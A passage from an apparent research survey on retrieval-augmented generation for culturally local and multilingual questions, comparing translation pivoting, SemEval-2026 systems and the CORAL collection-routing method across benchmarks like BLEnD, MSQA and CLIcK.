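|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled index, no translation | 48.6 | 41.7 | 43.3 |
| CrossRAG | 47.0 | 42.6 | 49.4 |
| QTT-RAG | 49.0 | 44.3 | 47.9 |
| English pivoting | 58.8 | 52.8 | 55.3 |
| DELTA | 62.7 | 56.2 | 58.0 |

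CrossRAG helped DeepSeek but slightly harmed Qwen3, so its value depends on the answering model. English pivoting beat the untranslated pooled index by 10 to 12 points, but did worse than that index in Ranaldi and colleagues' tests on the same dataset. The two teams used different retrievers and models, but the conflicting results may have more to do with Ranaldi and colleagues requiring answers in the question's language.

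DELTA's results raise the same suspicion about scoring. With Qwen3, its scores for the seven languages were all between 62.4% and 63.3%, while those for the untranslated pooled index ranged from 37.5% to 63.8%. Such even scores would be surprising if the model had answered in seven languages, but not if it had answered in English.

The English wording also helps at the answering stage. With the passages kept fixed, adding only the English translation to the question raised the average score from 63.1% to 71.6%. For 1,235 of 16,828 questions (7.3%), DELTA did retrieve a gold page that English pivoting had missed, but this figure doesn't subtract any pages that only pivoting found.

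In one case that the paper presents as a failure, the question was who was president during the Korean War. The reference answer was the American presidents Harry Truman and Dwight Eisenhower. DELTA added South Korean names and titles to the query, and the system answered Syngman Rhee, South Korea's president at the time. That is probably the better answer for someone asking in Korean. It counts as wrong on *MKQA* because an English speaker originally asked the question, so a repair that makes answers more local can lower the score on this test.

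### Facts that translation can't supply

All these repairs work only if the collection contains the answer in some language. Ogundepo and colleagues searched English or French Wikipedia for answers to their African-language questions, and annotators found none for 27% of them. The share ranged from 12% for Twi to 41% for Bemba. People had translated these questions, so machine translation didn't cause the failures, although the search may have missed some pages with answers.

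The gap can be much larger for questions chosen to test local knowledge. For *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), native speakers wrote 1,064 questions in 11 languages from local sources such as dictionaries, official websites and folklore sites. The researchers found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions (4.7%).

Without search, translating the *MSQA* questions into English raised the score from 21.1% to 25.5%. With web search, the score was 25.9% in the original language and 25.8% in English, so translation no longer helped. Chen and colleagues selected questions that English sources were unlikely to answer, so 4.7% is far too low an estimate for everyday questions. *MSQA* also includes no African languages, and its least-resourced languages are probably Malay, Thai and Indonesian.

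Lee and colleagues point out that translation methods usually search one fixed pool of documents, which may not be the right pool for the question.

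## Whether retrieved cultural information improves answers

Several teams have tested whether retrieved cultural information improves a model's answers by comparing its answers with and without text from a collection or the web. Retrieval often helps a model choose the right fact, but the gain varies widely by model and country, and some answers get worse.

### A purpose-built collection against web search

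Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested three models from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and OLMo 2 7B. Each answered the same English questions on its own and then with passages from a cultural collection the team had compiled. Gemini also answered with Google search, which the team couldn't connect to the other two models.

| Source in the collection | Content | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| CultureAtlas | Summaries of Wikipedia articles | 239,376 |
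| Cube | Names of dishes, landmarks and art forms, each with a country | 198,896 |
| CultureBank | Descriptions of customs from TikTok and Reddit | 22,990 |
| SeeGULL | Stereotypes about nationalities | 6,871 |

The collection was large but poorly matched to the test. Cube's entries are short sentences such as "Gangan drumming is an art concept in Nigeria". They cover eight countries, but only the United States was also among the ten countries in the test of everyday knowledge. About 42% of the collection therefore contained almost no information about Ethiopia, Iran or Indonesia.

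The system retrieved five entries per question. In some runs the model received all five when answering, and in others it received only those it had first classified as relevant.

The everyday-knowledge test used about 34,000 multiple-choice questions from *BLEnD*. The social-norms test used NormAd, a set of about 2,600 short stories in which the model must judge whether a character's behaviour is acceptable. One version gives the model only the country, while the other also gives the value that should decide the judgement, such as respect and modesty. The table shows which method worked best for each model.

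| Test | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | Web search | Collection, all five entries | Collection with relevance check, or no retrieval |
| Norms, country given | Web search | Collection with relevance check | Collection with relevance check |
| Norms, country and value given | Web search | No retrieval | No significant difference |

On questions about Ethiopia, search raised Gemini's accuracy from 60.3% to 74.2%, while the best version of the collection reached 62.9%. Averaged over the three models and all ten countries, the collection's best setting scored 80.5%, not significantly better than no retrieval (p = .09). With so many questions, even a small real improvement would normally be statistically significant, so the collection's overall benefit on this test was slight at most.

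The researchers attribute the web's advantage mainly to its size. That is plausible, but Google also ranked Gemini's web results, while the collection used a simple embedding search that the researchers consider weak. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the web did better because of better documents or a better search engine. The choice of model mattered too, since GPT-4o mini with the collection did slightly better on everyday knowledge than Gemini with the whole web.

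### Stereotypes from the web

The same experiment also showed a drawback. The model answered about 4,600 questions about a person's nationality, given only a single trait. One question describes "a fighter" and offers Albanian, Afghan, Filipino and Guyanese. The model could also answer with a question mark if unsure, which was the only answer counted as correct.

Gemini without retrieval did best of all the combinations. With web search, it chose the stereotyped nationality much more often. The researchers suggest that web pages repeat stereotypes, which the model then treats as facts.

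By contrast, adding all five entries from the purpose-built collection made stereotyped answers slightly less common, averaged over the three models, even though the collection contains thousands of stereotypes. This may be because the collection labels each claim as a stereotype, as in "One stereotype of Japanese is conventional", whereas a web page may state the same thing as a fact. If so, keeping such labels in the prompt could reduce the harm, but the study didn't test this.

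The test also measures how readily a model says it's unsure. Search gives the model material to answer with, which may make it less likely to decline even when the material is useless. Few people ask a chatbot to guess a nationality, but the result suggests a similar risk for more ordinary questions, such as what families in West Java eat. Travel pages may repeatedly mention the same famous dish.

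### Knowing facts and being fluent in a culture

To test writing as well as factual knowledge, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues turned ten of the test questions into requests for stories and adapted each to ten countries. Gemini wrote stories using three methods, which were no retrieval, retrieval from the collection, and web search. Nine people from each country each rated 30 stories from 0 to 4 for how culturally informed they were, without knowing which method had produced which story. This gave 2,700 ratings.

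The ratings did not differ significantly between the methods (p = .827). If the methods made no difference, chance would produce variation at least this large about 83% of the time. The study had enough raters to detect a fairly small effect.

The researchers see this as support for their distinction between knowing facts about a culture and being fluent in it. One of their sample stories illustrates this with a mistake that a longer list of Mexican dishes wouldn't have prevented. In the version without retrieval, a Mexican grandmother invites her family to "a traditional cenaduría" as if it were a family gathering, but a cenaduría is a simple restaurant that serves evening meals.

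However, the story task is weak evidence that retrieval can't improve fluency. With search, Gemini sometimes summarised information about the topic instead of telling a story, and raters marked those responses down. This failure to follow instructions may have hidden some benefit from search.

The requests also needed few facts. "What is the most popular fruit in Ethiopia?" became a request for a story about people in Ethiopia eating fruit, which a model can write without knowing which fruit is most popular. In the Mexican example, the stories written with retrieval named more dishes and games, but a single score can't show whether raters noticed these details and found them unimportant. Having raters mark factual errors, unnatural wording and dull writing separately would have been more informative.

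All the stories were in English, so the study says nothing about whether a model can write naturally in Amharic or Persian.

### Questions that newer models find hard

*MSQA*, introduced in the previous section, tests much newer models on 1,064 questions from local sources. Chen and colleagues put each question to 21 models five times in its original language, without search. The table shows a selection. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly.

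| Model | Correct (%) | No definite answer (%) | Wrong (%) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9 | 2.6 | 29.6 | 68.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 1.7 | 43.2 | 55.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1 | 17.8 | 34.1 | 52.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5 | 38.8 | 21.7 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.5 | 4.1 | 51.4 | 45.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 39.0 | 6.8 | 54.2 | 40.4 |
| Doubao 2.0 Lite | 38.3 | 1.9 | 59.8 | 38.6 |

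Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the answers, but people who checked 600 of its judgements agreed with 98% of them and found no sign that it favoured its own answers. The choice of questions may have helped Gemini more than its role as judge did. Before accepting a question, the team tried it on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao, and sometimes revised or replaced questions that these models answered easily. The team didn't use any Gemini or Claude model in that step, so the test may be harder for the GPT, DeepSeek and Doubao families.

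Claude Opus 4.7 ranks below Opus 4.6, although it gave far fewer wrong answers. It scored 16.9 in Thai, compared with 51.0 for Opus 4.6. A newer version is unlikely to have lost that much knowledge, so it probably declined to answer many of the Thai questions. Someone who needs to know which form to take to a government office is usually better off with no answer than with a wrong one.

The language scores are a poor guide to how well models perform in languages with less text. Gemini scored 71.0 in Thai and 70.4 in Malay but 52.8 in Japanese, which has far more text online. However, the Thai questions were easier on average than the Japanese ones. Only 258 of the questions are in Malay, Thai or Indonesian, probably the test's least-resourced languages.

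#### Confident and unstable answers

Chen and colleagues also asked models to state their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. For most models, only 20% to 50% of answers were correct even when the stated confidence was above 90%. The researchers summarise the mismatch as the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{k=1}^{10}\frac{|B_k|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_k)-\text{conf}(B_k)\bigr|$$

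The formula sorts n answers into ten groups by stated confidence. It finds the gap between the percentage of correct answers and the average confidence in each group B_k, then averages the gaps, weighting each by its group's size. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in 80 answers and gets 40% of them right, and states 55% confidence in another 20 and gets 45% of those right. Its error is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 10 = 46 points.

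Calibration error was 39.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.2 for Qwen3-Next. It was still 34.1 for GPT-5.2, whose calibration the paper calls "reasonable". A user can't rely on any of these models' confidence to tell which of their answers about local facts may be wrong.

The team asked each question up to 32 times to see how stable the answers were. One measure counted a question as correct if any answer was right, and the other counted it only if every answer was right. The gap between the two scores widened with more attempts, which the researchers take as evidence that the models don't hold the facts reliably.

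The models' answers vary, but the size of the gap between being right at least once and being right every time is easy to over-interpret. A model with a 10% chance of being right on each attempt would give at least one correct answer in 32 attempts about 97% of the time (1 − 0.9³²), and would almost never be right every time. In practice, two people who ask the same question may get different answers, each stated with confidence. Passages that contain the answer might make responses more stable, but the experiment didn't repeat the questions with search.

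#### What web search added

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues gave some of the models results from the same web-search system. GPT-5.2 and Doubao 2.0 Lite gained 4 to 5 percentage points, but DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 18.5%.

That last figure doesn't fit the main results, in which DeepSeek V3.2 answered 39.0% of the questions correctly without search. The search experiment must have used harder questions, different settings or stricter scoring, but the paper doesn't say which. It says that only some models took part, but not which questions they answered. If the experiment covered the whole test, a gain of 4 to 5 points would be about 43 to 53 questions, but on a small sample it could be only a few. The paper's translation comparison, described in the previous section, has the same problem.

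The researchers attribute the small gains to search engines indexing local sources poorly and models failing to use what the search finds. Either explanation could be true, but they didn't report how often the search results contained the answer, which would have separated the two. They also couldn't connect Gemini 3.1 Pro to the search system, so the strongest model in the main test wasn't tested with search.

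### Retrieval in the SemEval-2026 competition

SemEval is an annual series of competitions for language-processing systems. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that extended *BLEnD* to 33 combinations of language and place, including Morocco, Sri Lanka, Ireland and the Basque Country. Sixty-two teams submitted final results for short-answer questions, multiple-choice questions or both. The organisers also ran GPT-4.1 and a Qwen3 model with simple prompts and no retrieval.

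#### Short answers

The top-ranked short-answer system, king001, used RAG. It identified the region in the question, retrieved passages about that region, and had GPT-5.2 write the answer. Its average over 31 sets of new questions was 59.5%, the same as GPT-4.1's without retrieval, though results on individual sets differed widely.

| Place and language | king001, with retrieval (%) | GPT-4.1, no retrieval (%) |
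|---|---|---|
| Ecuador, Spanish | 69.8 | 53.2 |
| Basque Country, Basque | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Ireland, Irish | 48.8 | 41.0 |
| Morocco, Arabic | 32.0 | 31.2 |
| Sri Lanka, Tamil | 36.0 | 38.6 |
| France, French | 72.6 | 78.6 |
| Singapore, Tamil | 51.0 | 65.2 |

The gains in Basque and Irish may not be due to retrieval, because king001 also used a newer model than GPT-4.1. Another team did almost as well in both languages by answering in English and translating the answers back. A fair test would compare GPT-5.2 with and without the passages.

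Scoring adds more uncertainty, because the organisers scored answers by matching words, much as the original *BLEnD* did. When one team had people assess its Persian answers, its score was 18 percentage points higher than under automatic scoring. Differences of a few points between systems may therefore reflect how the answers were worded.

On the original *BLEnD* questions, whose answers have been public since 2024, king001 scored 97.8% for Ethiopia in both Amharic and English. GPT-4.1 scored 35.4% and 42.2%. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that some newer models were trained on the published data, so they base their main comparison on the new questions. Retrieval can also leak answers if the search results or document collection include the published test. Anyone testing RAG on a public benchmark should check the retrieved passages for the test's questions and answers.

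#### Simorgh and the region bonus

Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara (2026), in *Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7*, describe a system that includes the region in its ranking. For each multiple-choice question, it scores passages by shared keywords (using a standard formula called BM25) and by the similarity of their embeddings. It then adds a bonus if the passage mentions the region:

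$$\text{score}=(0.4\times\text{BM25}+0.6\times\text{similarity})\times(1+\text{bonus})$$

The bonus is 0.3 for a passage that mentions the region and 0 otherwise. The system gives the five highest-scoring passages to Qwen3 14B and picks the letter from A to D that the model rates most likely.

The table compares Simorgh with the organisers' two models. The first five rows use new questions and the rest use the original ones.

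| Place | Simorgh (%) | Qwen3, no retrieval (%) | GPT-4.1, no retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | 90 | 97 | 99 |
| Ireland | 86 | 87 | 91 |
| Australia | 85 | 92 | 90 |
| Basque Country | 76 | 91 | 93 |
| Sweden | 68 | 88 | 92 |
| United Kingdom | 87 | 96 | 97 |
| United States | 85 | 93 | 95 |
| Iran | 64 | 78 | 80 |
| Northern Nigeria | 60 | 76 | 79 |
| Ethiopia | 55 | 68 | 77 |

Simorgh averaged 77.0% on the new questions, compared with 89.6% for Qwen3 and 92.7% for GPT-4.1. It also had the largest gap between the United Kingdom and Ethiopia, at more than 30 points, compared with 28 for Qwen3 and 20 for GPT-4.1. These results do not support the suggestion by Simorgh's developers that retrieval narrowed the usual gap between well-documented and poorly documented cultures.

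The low scores don't prove that the region bonus did harm, either. Simorgh ran a compressed version of a fairly small model, and the organisers don't state the size of the Qwen3 model they used. Bayrami Asl Tekanlou and colleagues give no figures for their own model without retrieval or for their ranking without the bonus. Every question in this part of the contest was in English, although their paper describes the results as differences between languages. A low score for Ethiopia therefore reflects trouble with Ethiopian customs rather than Amharic.

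#### Other systems that searched

Several other teams added retrieved text to multiple-choice questions, but none whose scores can be compared with GPT-4.1 without retrieval did better than it. Models Without Borders, which tailored its web searches to the place and language, averaged 82.3% on the new questions, and CultRAG, which searched a purpose-built collection, averaged 82.7%. The winning system scored 94.8% without retrieval, by having several copies of GPT-5 mini debate the answers they disagreed on. Because the teams used different models, the ranking is weak evidence about the effect of retrieval.

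CultRAG's developers compared their system with and without retrieval. According to Ousidhoum and colleagues, retrieval improved answers about Japan and Ethiopia but sometimes worsened those about the United Kingdom and the United States. This fits the idea that retrieval helps mainly by supplying information the model lacks. When the model can already answer correctly, a retrieved passage adds little and may cause an error.

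Bogdanova, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FLANS at SemEval-2026 Task 7*, tested small models that can run on a laptop. One of their systems combined live DuckDuckGo searches with a local collection built from Wikipedia. In development tests, adding the collection to the web search raised multiple-choice accuracy from 83.3% to 91.7% in Chinese but lowered it from 72.2% to 61.1% in Spanish. The team suspects that the Spanish collection contained irrelevant material.

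Those changes may amount to only one correct answer gained and two lost, because the percentages fit a test of about 12 Chinese questions and 18 Spanish ones. On short answers in Chinese, the collection had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 66.7% to 33.3%. The wording of the instructions mattered at least as much. In another of the team's systems, rewriting the prompt raised average short-answer accuracy from 16.2% to 44.4% with the same collection.

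None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Retrieval may help those models less if they already recall more local facts, or more if they are better at searching and ignoring bad results. The published scores can't show which effect is larger.

### When retrieved passages make answers worse

In the norms test, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found the half-matching passages described earlier, which fit the country or the situation but not both. One NormAd story is set at a friend's house in Egypt, where Sarah greets each guest individually before sitting down. The model could be led to the wrong rule by a passage about giving presents to a host in Egypt, which matches only the country, or by one about greeting guests in Sweden, which matches only the situation.

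A region bonus like Simorgh's helps with only one of these errors. Suppose the passage about presents names Egypt and scores 0.60 before the bonus, while an article on how to greet guests, written for Egyptian readers, scores 0.75 but never names the country. The bonus raises the first passage to 0.78, so it outranks the article that answers the question. Local sources may be especially likely to be outranked this way, because people writing for their neighbours have little reason to name their country. Recording each document's origin and basing the bonus on that, instead of on a mention in the text, would avoid the problem.

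Checking each passage for relevance before using it also helps. In the norms test, averaged over the three models, answers were significantly better with the check than with all five entries. The improvement was limited because the same model did both the checking and the answering. A model with little information about Egyptian etiquette may fail to filter out a rule about presents when the question is about greetings.

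The search query can introduce irrelevant passages too. When Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues included the four answer options in the query, everyday-knowledge scores fell if the model received all five entries and rose slightly if it checked them first. This is likely because the options came from different countries. A query that mentions Real Madrid and Persepolis will tend to find passages about Spanish and Iranian football, even if the question is about Ethiopia.

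CultRAG's developers propose searching only when the model's confidence is low, which might prevent the losses on British and American questions. But the *MSQA* results suggest that this would leave many errors uncorrected, because models often report more than 90% confidence in wrong answers about local culture. Until confidence scores are more reliable for the regions concerned, it is safer to search by default when a question is about local culture and let the model reject passages that don't fit.

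## Choosing which collection to search

A model that can reject bad passages still needs good ones to answer from. If only the Korean edition of Wikipedia describes a custom, a system that searches the English edition won't find a useful passage, even if it rewords the question. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a system should choose which collections to search for each question and change them when the results are poor. Their system, CORAL, does this with 13 language editions of Wikipedia.

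One example is a question in Korean about how many times family members bow to their ancestors during a jesa, a Korean memorial rite. A search of all 13 editions pooled into one index returned, among other things, a general description of jesa and a French text about first-birthday celebrations, but nothing that gave the number. CORAL found a Korean passage stating that the person who leads the rite bows twice.

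That passage was presumably also in the pooled index, since that index held the same 13 editions. Choosing a collection can therefore help even when it adds no documents, by removing those that outrank a local passage. Rewording the question can't supply a missing document, but it might raise the rank of one already in the index.

### Improving a search within one collection

Most earlier methods improve a search without changing which collection is searched. Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trained Llama 2 models to decide whether to search at all, grade each passage for relevance, and check whether the passages support the answer. On 1,399 questions about obscure subjects, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 54.9%, compared with 38.2% for Llama 2 7B with ordinary retrieval. But Self-RAG doesn't rewrite the question or choose a collection, so if every passage is irrelevant,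 it can grade them as irrelevant but can't search a different collection.

*RQ-RAG* (Chan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained a model of the same size to rewrite a question, split it into simpler ones, or make an ambiguous one more specific. Such a model might turn a question about "the emergency number" into a search that names a country. The trained model averaged 68.3% over three tests, compared with 66.4% for Self-RAG.

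RQ-RAG also compared DuckDuckGo, Bing and Wikipedia as search sources and concluded that the choice hardly mattered. It changed the score by less than 2 points on two sets of science questions, whose answers are the same everywhere, but on questions about obscure subjects the model scored 57.1% with DuckDuckGo and 52.6% with Wikipedia. The source mattered most when the facts were hardest to find, and the facts needed for region-embedded questions are also hard to find.

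At least one earlier method changes its source depending on the passages it retrieves. *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a small model scores each retrieved passage. If at least one score is high, the system uses the retrieved passages. If all the scores are very low, it discards them and searches the web. Otherwise, it combines both sources.

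The scores run from −1 to 1, and *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the lower threshold for one test as −0.99. The system therefore discards its original passages only when the small model rates all of them as almost certainly useless. Its web search also favours authoritative pages such as Wikipedia, so a question about a village custom could lead back to the same encyclopedia.

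### How CORAL chooses and revises

CORAL gives one large language model two jobs, planner and critic, and uses a different model to write the answer. The loop has five steps:

1. The planner reads the question and picks up to three Wikipedia editions, always including the one in the question's language.
2. The retriever finds the five closest passages in each edition.
3. The critic scores every passage, explains its scores, and discards the weak ones.
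4. The critic decides whether the remaining passages are enough to answer the question.
5. If they aren't, the planner receives the critic's reasons and must change the editions, the search query or both. The system then searches again, keeping the passages it has already accepted.

When the loop ends, the answering model receives the five best passages.

One question was which region of the United States people usually associate with oil. The first search returned passages about an Algerian oil town and an oil field in Albania, and the critic rejected them all. The planner then rewrote the question as one about "oil production or the oil industry" in the United States. The second search found passages in English, Spanish and Chinese that named Texas. All three editions cover Texas well, so this example shows how the loop recovers from a bad search but not whether it can find a local fact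 that few passages mention.

#### Scoring a passage

The critic gives each passage four whole-number scores from 0 to 5. They measure its relevance (r), its usefulness for answering the question (u), how clear and specific it is (c), and its compatibility with the question's language, culture and subject area (k). The total is

$$s=r+\tfrac{1}{2}(u+c+k)$$

To pass, a document needs a total of at least 6 and a score of at least 2 on every measure. A document that scores 4 for relevance, 3 for usefulness, 2 for specificity and 1 for compatibility has a total of 4 + ½(3 + 2 + 1) = 7, but the critic still rejects it because its compatibility score is below 2.

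This minimum can remove a page about another country that a relevance score alone would let through. Above the minimum, though, compatibility counts only half as much as relevance. If someone in Spain asks for the emergency number, the critic might give an American page 5, 5, 5 and 2 and a Spanish page 4, 4, 4 and 5, with compatibility as the last score. The American page would then rank first, with a total of 11 against 10.5. The rule works only if the critic scores a bad mismatch 0 or 1.

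The compatibility score also combines language with culture. If the question is in English, an Amharic page about Ethiopia could score lower because of its language, even though its content fits the question.

### Results on everyday knowledge

Lee and colleagues used 5,081 multiple-choice questions from *BLEnD* and 1,345 from CLIcK, a Korean-language test of Korean culture. They divided the *BLEnD* results into three groups using the scale of language resources described earlier. The low-resource group contains 1,553 questions about Ethiopia, Northern Nigeria, Assam, Azerbaijan and West Java.

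The table shows the results with Llama 3.2 3B as the answering model. CORAL used either gpt-oss-120B or Qwen3-235B as its planner and critic.

| Method | Low-resource (%) | Mid-resource (%) | High-resource (%) | CLIcK (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 55.65 | 63.06 | 69.29 | 48.10 |
| Search in the question's language | 56.80 | 65.47 | 71.31 | 53.53 |
| English pivoting | already in English | already in English | already in English | 56.06 |
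| Pooled index | 56.48 | 65.92 | 69.84 | 50.78 |
| CrossRAG | 57.83 | 66.83 | 69.76 | 53.75 |
| CORAL, gpt-oss-120B | 60.47 | 69.10 | 73.51 | 58.66 |
| CORAL, Qwen3-235B | 61.83 | 70.41 | 72.76 | 58.88 |

CORAL scored highest in every column. For the low-resource group, it scored 4.00 points higher than CrossRAG, the best fixed method, which translates passages from a pooled index into English. The paper's abstract gives this gain as 3.58 points, but that figure matches the mid-resource column (70.41 − 66.83).

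#### The local Wikipedia on its own

Instead of using a planner, a system could follow a fixed rule, such as always searching the edition in the local language. Lee and colleagues tested this by telling the system which edition belonged to each place. On the low-resource questions, searching only that edition scored 51.89%, almost 4 points lower than not searching at all.

Small local editions probably explain part of the drop. The system always retrieved five passages, however poor, and the prompt included an instruction to use them as evidence. But the score also fell in the high-resource group, from 69.29% to 67.43%, and that group includes the large Spanish, Chinese and Arabic editions. Such a small answering model may have had difficulty reading passages in another language, and the questions in *BLEnD* are about everyday habits that encyclopedias often leave out.

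Searching the local and English editions together scored 56.06% in the low-resource group, slightly less than the 56.80% for English alone. So adding the right local edition wasn't enough to raise the score. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence for choosing collections question by question, but CORAL, unlike the fixed rules, also had a powerful critic to remove bad passages.

#### Choosing, rewriting and filtering

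The researchers then started from the pooled index and added CORAL's features in turn. The table shows how many percentage points each one added.

| Planner and critic | Feature added | Low-resource | Mid-resource | High-resource | CLIcK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | Choosing editions | 1.56 | 4.14 | 2.92 | 6.47 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Rewriting the query | 2.36 | −0.96 | 0.75 | 1.41 |
| Qwen3-235B | Choosing editions | 3.09 | 3.78 | 1.80 | 6.62 |
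| Qwen3-235B | Rewriting the query | 2.19 | 0.71 | 1.14 | 1.48 |

Choosing editions made most of the difference on CLIcK and in the mid-resource group. In the low-resource group, rewriting queries added about as much as choosing editions. Two of the researchers classified 158 rewritten queries from CLIcK. About 54% were narrower than the originals, often because they added a detail that the critic had found missing, and 33% were only reworded.

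Lee and colleagues added query rewriting only after the planner could choose editions, so this experiment doesn't test the argument behind CORAL, that rewriting is not enough when the system searches the wrong collection. Testing that would require rewriting queries while keeping the collection fixed.

The critic's contribution is also unclear. CORAL can retrieve 15 passages in a single round, five from each of three editions, and a very large model then picks the best five. The fixed methods retrieve only five and use them all. Wang and colleagues found that a set of 50 passages often contained enough for a better answer than the system gave, so careful selection from a pooled index might achieve much of CORAL's gain. Running CORAL's critic on the top 15 passages from the pooled index would show how much choosing the collection adds.

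### How much comes from the larger models

The planner and critic had about 40 or 80 times as many parameters as Llama 3.2 3B. Models that large may have already learned what people in Iran eat for breakfast, so the critic could keep the passages that support the answer. It is instructed to assess how much each passage helps in constructing a correct answer.

Lee and colleagues don't report how well the planner models answer the questions by themselves. With Qwen3-235B as planner and Llama 3.2 3B writing the answers, CORAL averaged 67.8% on the original *BLEnD* questions. The Qwen3 model that Ousidhoum and colleagues ran without retrieval averaged 89.6% on their new multiple-choice questions. This comparison is rough, because the two sets of questions cover different places and the Qwen3 models may differ in size. Even so, a developer who is already paying to run a large planner might get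 better answers by having the planner write them.

The planner models' training data could also include *BLEnD*'s questions and answers, since both models came out after the answers did. The contamination that Ousidhoum and colleagues warn about could therefore affect CORAL too, even if its small answering model was never trained on the questions.

The gain is still useful even though the planner is knowledgeable, because the answering model receives real Wikipedia passages. This gives the user a source to check, which a large model answering from memory wouldn't provide. But the method may work best for facts the planner already knows and worst for the local facts that people most need a search to find.

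Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, found a pattern like this in English fact-checking. They asked models to write a passage about a claim, then added the passage to the search query. For claims about Wikipedia subjects, keyword search alone found 31% of the correct evidence in its top five results. With a passage from GPT-4o-mini, the figure was 40.5% when the passage included a statement the evidence supported, but 23.8% when it didn't.

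Claims that GPT-4o-mini had little information about may also have been harder to search for, so the added text didn't necessarily do harm. CORAL's rewrites are usually shorter than a whole invented passage, too. But the result is a good reason to report separately how CORAL does on questions that its planner gets wrong without searching. Testing CORAL with a small model as the planner and critic would also be useful.

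#### Other answering models

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with five more answering models. The next table averages their results for the five low-resource places. "Best fixed method" means the best of English-only search, the pooled index and CrossRAG.

| Answering model | No retrieval (%) | Best fixed method (%) | CORAL, gpt-oss-120B (%) | CORAL, Qwen3-235B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
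| Llama 3.2 1B | 46.8 | 51.9 | 52.4 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 50.2 | 53.6 | 59.1 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.7 | 57.8 | 60.5 | 61.8 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 53.1 | 54.2 | 58.5 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.7 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 61.4 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 59.0 | 57.8 | 61.9 | 58.7 |

The gain almost disappears with Llama 3.2 1B, perhaps because the model is too weak to use better passages. On CLIcK, CORAL scored at most 48.3% with this model, while one of the fixed methods scored 52.1%. These results don't fit the researchers' suggestion that CORAL's benefit depends very little on the answering model.

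Every fixed method lowered the scores of the two models that did best without retrieval, Qwen3 8B and Ministral 3 14B. CORAL raised their scores by 1.7 and 2.9 points over no retrieval with gpt-oss-120B as planner, but Ministral did slightly worse than without retrieval when Qwen3-235B was the planner. The largest answering model had 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much stronger models in use in late 2026.

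CORAL was also compared with Self-RAG, with each system given one passage and an answering model based on Llama 2 7B. CORAL's largest lead was 12.1 points, on Spanish-language cultures, but it scored 2.2 points lower than Self-RAG for Assam. The comparison is uneven because Self-RAG grades passages with its own 7-billion-parameter model, while CORAL uses Qwen3-235B.

#### Which places gained

The low-resource average also hides large differences between places. The table averages the six answering models, with gpt-oss-120B as CORAL's planner and critic.

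| Place | No retrieval (%) | Best fixed method (%) | CORAL (%) | Gain over the fixed method (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Java | 55.8 | 60.9 | 67.3 | 6.4 |
| Assam | 53.7 | 53.9 | 56.7 | 2.8 |
| Northern Nigeria | 51.1 | 49.9 | 52.3 | 2.4 |
| Azerbaijan | 61.2 | 63.8 | 66.0 | 2.2 |
| Ethiopia | 48.6 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 1.0 |

West Java gained by far the most. For questions about it, the planner often chose the Indonesian edition of Wikipedia along with the Sundanese one, and more of the passages that passed the critic's checks were in Indonesian. This makes sense because the Indonesian edition is large and covers the same country.

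Ethiopia has no such neighbour among the 13 editions. With four of the six answering models, CORAL scored exactly the same on Ethiopia as English-only search. Its average gain of 1.0 point equals about three of the 335 questions. CORAL seems to help most where a better-resourced collection covers the same place, and Amharic and Hausa speakers may gain little until someone adds such a collection.

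### What the test leaves out

The *BLEnD* questions were all in English and usually named the country. The planner therefore had to work out that a question about Iran might need the Persian edition, but it usually didn't have to infer which country the user meant. The experiment also doesn't show how CORAL would handle a question in Amharic, since the only non-English questions were the Korean ones in CLIcK.

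CORAL also chooses collections by language rather than by place. Spain and Mexico share one Wikipedia edition, as do North and South Korea, so the planner can't search only Mexican sources. None of the collections include Nigerian newspapers or government sites in English. Lee and colleagues recognise that Wikipedia leaves out much local knowledge and suggest adding official websites, local news and community sources. Choosing the right collection would probably matter more then, because each would contain facts that the others lack.

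The loop also requires more computation. It averaged 1.34 rounds per question on BLEnD and 1.52 on CLIcK. The planner used about 1,800 tokens per question and the critic about 21,500.

### Other ways to route a question

Routing means sending a question to one of several sources, and the idea is much older than RAG. *Agent-centric Information Access* (2025) describes earlier work on federated search, which sends a query to several independent databases and merges the results. Recent RAG systems mostly choose between kinds of source. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the examples are company documents, the web, a sales database and a code index, and fixed rules, a trained classifier or a language model can make the choice.

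Rules are easy to inspect. In *Learning to Route* (2025), experts write the rules, and one of them adds three points to the database's score when a question asks for numbers. A similar rule could raise the score of a collection of Kenyan government documents when a question mentions a Kenyan tax or ministry, but it would miss questions without such a clue.

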